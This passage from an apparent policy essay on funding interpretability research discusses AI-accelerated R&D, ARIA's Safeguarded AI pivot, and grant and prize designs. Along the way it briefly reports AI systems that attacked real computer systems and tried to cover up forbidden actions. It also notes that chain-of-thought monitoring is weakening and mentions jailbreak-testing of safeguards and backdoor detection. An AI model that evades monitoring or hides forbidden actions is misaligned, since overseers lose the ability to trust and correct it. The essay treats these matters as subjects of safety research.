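The other goal concerned jailbreaks. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to build an internal method at least as good at getting past its chemical- and biological-weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic said it was only moderately confident of meeting the January 2027 deadline. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished on October 6. The company judged the result itself, which is a weakness. But the goal compared a machine with people doing the same job, so it didn't require a theory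 of why jailbreaks work. An interpretability milestone could make the same kind of comparison, as in the one-year dictionary trial suggested earlier.

### Would a plan outlast the models it studies?

Better-worded milestones don't help if the models change faster than the plan. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. It concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

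The figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

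If models keep changing at twice the old pace, they will change as much during a five-year project as they used to in ten years. At 1.1 times the old pace, the equivalent is five and a half years, and at 2.9 times it is more than fourteen. Only the slowest of these paces would leave a normal FRO plan roughly as safe as it was when Marblestone and Rodriques proposed FROs in 2020.

Tests become outdated, just as tools do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure. A program manager who sets the final test in the first year may find it far too easy by the third.

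Anthropic's interpretability researchers have already shortened their plans. For years they mainly pursued a long-term agenda of breaking models into parts and explaining how the parts interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors research it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The upper limit of 18 months is half the length of the shortest FRO.

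One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may be losing an easier way to monitor models. Developers can often catch a problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Methods that read activations directly are therefore becoming more urgent. The other main reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why they did this.

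This is strong evidence about what is useful inside an AI company, because Lindsey's team knows what the newest models are like. It is weaker evidence against long projects elsewhere, because Anthropic can change its team's priorities at any time and has staff on hand for the next urgent problem. If every company team concentrates on the next 18 months, outsiders have more reason to build tools that take longer, provided the tools will still be useful when they are ready.

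The Jacobian lens from the spider example suggests which things those might be. It already has a successor, the J++ lens. The original averages measurements from many positions in the text with equal weight, although some are very noisy. The new version, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate lens to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

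A three-year plan to perfect the original lens would have been out of date within months. But the new lens, like the old one, is a single linear map for each layer, so any software that used the old lens can use the new one. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration. A funder can plan several years ahead for a platform for running and comparing lenses, as long as the plan doesn't specify which lens.

### Do AI agents close the engineering gap?

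FROs exist partly because universities can't assemble teams of engineers. A funder may not need such teams if AI agents can write the software.

In a controlled trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models were speeding developers up, but METR could no longer measure by how much because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The actual speedup was therefore probably larger than the data suggested.

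Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gain at Anthropic from METR's later assessment. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. The estimate treats research progress as depending equally on labor and on computing for experiments:

progress = √(labor × computing)

A model's ability also depends on how much computing goes into training it. So if better research alone makes models improve twice as fast, the research must be moving perhaps two to three times as fast. With computing unchanged, by the formula, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

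By the same formula, an outside laboratory would make only about 3.2 times as much progress if agents multiplied its labor by ten and its computing stayed the same. The formula is a simplification, and writing software needs less computing than experiments do, but the result suggests that an interpretability group should spend a growing share of its budget on chips.

Agents also leave people with more to check. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it hasn't kept up. In the more modest example given as support, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own, a job that would have taken an engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks. That job was also easy to check because errors would show up as differences from the original programs' output,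 whereas a misplaced hook in interpretability code can go unnoticed.

So AI narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If six people with agents could do the work of twenty, an organization paying $250,000 a person would cut its payroll from $5 million a year to $1.5 million. An ordinary grant could then pay for many tools that would otherwise need an FRO. But outsiders may still fall further behind the companies, which have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power to run them.

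### How Britain's Safeguarded AI changed course

One ARPA-style program, Safeguarded AI, has already had to deal with these issues. Britain's ARIA started the £59 million program in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The program tries to make AI trustworthy without anyone having to understand the model's internals, so it isn't interpretability research.

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for running a power grid. Under the original design, the system would also have to prove mathematically that the plan keeps the risk of a blackout below a stated limit. A separate program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed. The guarantee would be only as reliable as the mathematical model of the grid, so people would still have to check the model.

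ARIA divided this ARPA-style program into three parts: tools for writing such models and proofs, specialized AI that could use the tools, and applications in areas such as energy and clinical trials. For the AI, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered a single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the program's budget, to start a new organization very like an FRO. The formal call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), followed in April 2025. In the first phase, ARIA would pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

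ARIA cancelled the grant shortly before those proposals were due. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose AI from the big companies would soon do much of what the new organization was supposed to achieve. Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's technology chief replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive did too after one call.

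| | Original plan | Plan in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that AI can work under mathematical guarantees, and build agreement that powerful AI should have them | Use AI and mathematical proof to make society more resilient |
| The £18 million | Specialized AI, built by a new nonprofit | More ambitious tools, built sooner |
| Applications | Energy, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first |
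| Director | David Dalrymple | Nora Ammann |

The money moved because AI is advancing faster. The aim changed partly for a political reason. Ammann, who had been the program's technical specialist, thinks countries have become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers.

The new rules allow for continued change. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, teams can apply for cybersecurity funding at any time. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and the plan for the next few months can change, but an independent group still tests each system they build by attacking it.

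A program manager with real authority can evidently respond to fast progress. Three or four people stopped an £18 million project within a few conversations, which a council or a signed four-year contract would have made much harder. But applicants had already spent months on proposals that nobody would fund. The program could also redirect the money to tools for checking AI's work, which AI progress had made more valuable while making specialized AI less worth buying.

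It is too early to say whether the decision was right, and the account comes from the people who made it. Ammann defines success during the program's lifetime as "credible proof points" on important systems, sets no numerical target, and intends to keep updating what counts as ambitious. That is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it has made failure harder to recognize. The program ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists the upkeep of its open-source tools afterward as an unsolved question.

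### Grants, open calls and a prize

A funder who doubts that interpretability is ready for a program can make smaller commitments. Three recent examples leave more of the planning to researchers.

In 2026, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences asked for proposals to detect and reduce deception by language models. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, with optional access to its computers. Schmidt Sciences doesn't prescribe a method, but it wants interpretability tools that outperform methods without access to a model's weights. It excludes work on better sparse autoencoders unless the researchers test whether the autoencoders help with monitoring or steering. Grantees report their progress, but the funder doesn't use its meetings with them for evaluation.

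This arrangement suits a funder who knows which problem matters but not which method will solve it. A weak project costs at most $1 million, and the requirement to beat simpler methods largely serves as a milestone. But each team chooses its own tests, so the results may be as hard to compare as XAI's were.

The *TAIS RFP* (2025) from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is broader. It describes 21 areas of AI safety research, marks the funder's favorites and discourages applications in others. It also sets entry conditions. For example, anyone who claims to make a model forget something must test the claim against an attacker who has the model's weights.

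A broad list of research areas, like Open Philanthropy's list of 21, is better when nobody knows which problem will turn out to matter, because the funder can see where the good proposals are before committing. It also lets a funder set different priorities from earlier programs. TrojAI spent years on telling backdoored models from clean ones. Open Philanthropy gives that task lower priority because it is so hard, and prefers research on detecting the input that triggers a backdoor while the model is running. If TrojAI chose the wrong problem, funding work across many areas limits the harm from that choice.

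Martian's $1 million prize favors work on models that write code, where researchers can run the code to see whether it works. Martian judges papers by how much they could help make interpretability more general, useful, complete and scalable. Prizes are good at attracting people the funder has never heard of, and the funder doesn't have to guess in advance who will succeed.

But researchers have to pay for the work before they can win. A team with a 1 in 20 chance of winning $200,000 has expected winnings of $10,000, which wouldn't pay an engineer for a month. Prizes therefore work best for people who already have salaries and chips, and for ideas that are cheap to try.

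| Funder | What it pays for | When it pays | What it needn't know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Projects on deception in language models | Before the work, for one to three years | Which method will succeed |
| Open Philanthropy | Projects in 21 areas of AI safety | Before the work | Which problem matters most |
| Martian | Progress on four weaknesses of interpretability | Mostly once there is a paper to judge | Who will succeed |

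Short grants also limit the damage when models change, because a funder can revise its next call for proposals. But they do little to support a tool that people want to keep using.

An open call can also test whether the field is ready for a larger program. Schmidt Sciences calls its program a pilot and says it may invest much more if it sees signs of meaningful progress. Suppose a funder thinks the illustrative $32 million testbed program has a 40% chance of being worthwhile. Starting immediately means a 60% chance of wasting the money, or an expected loss of $19.2 million. A $3 million pilot that reliably settled the question would be cheap by comparison. If it took a year, though, models would improve in that time as much as they used to in two years, so the pilot should test something that will still matter when it ends.
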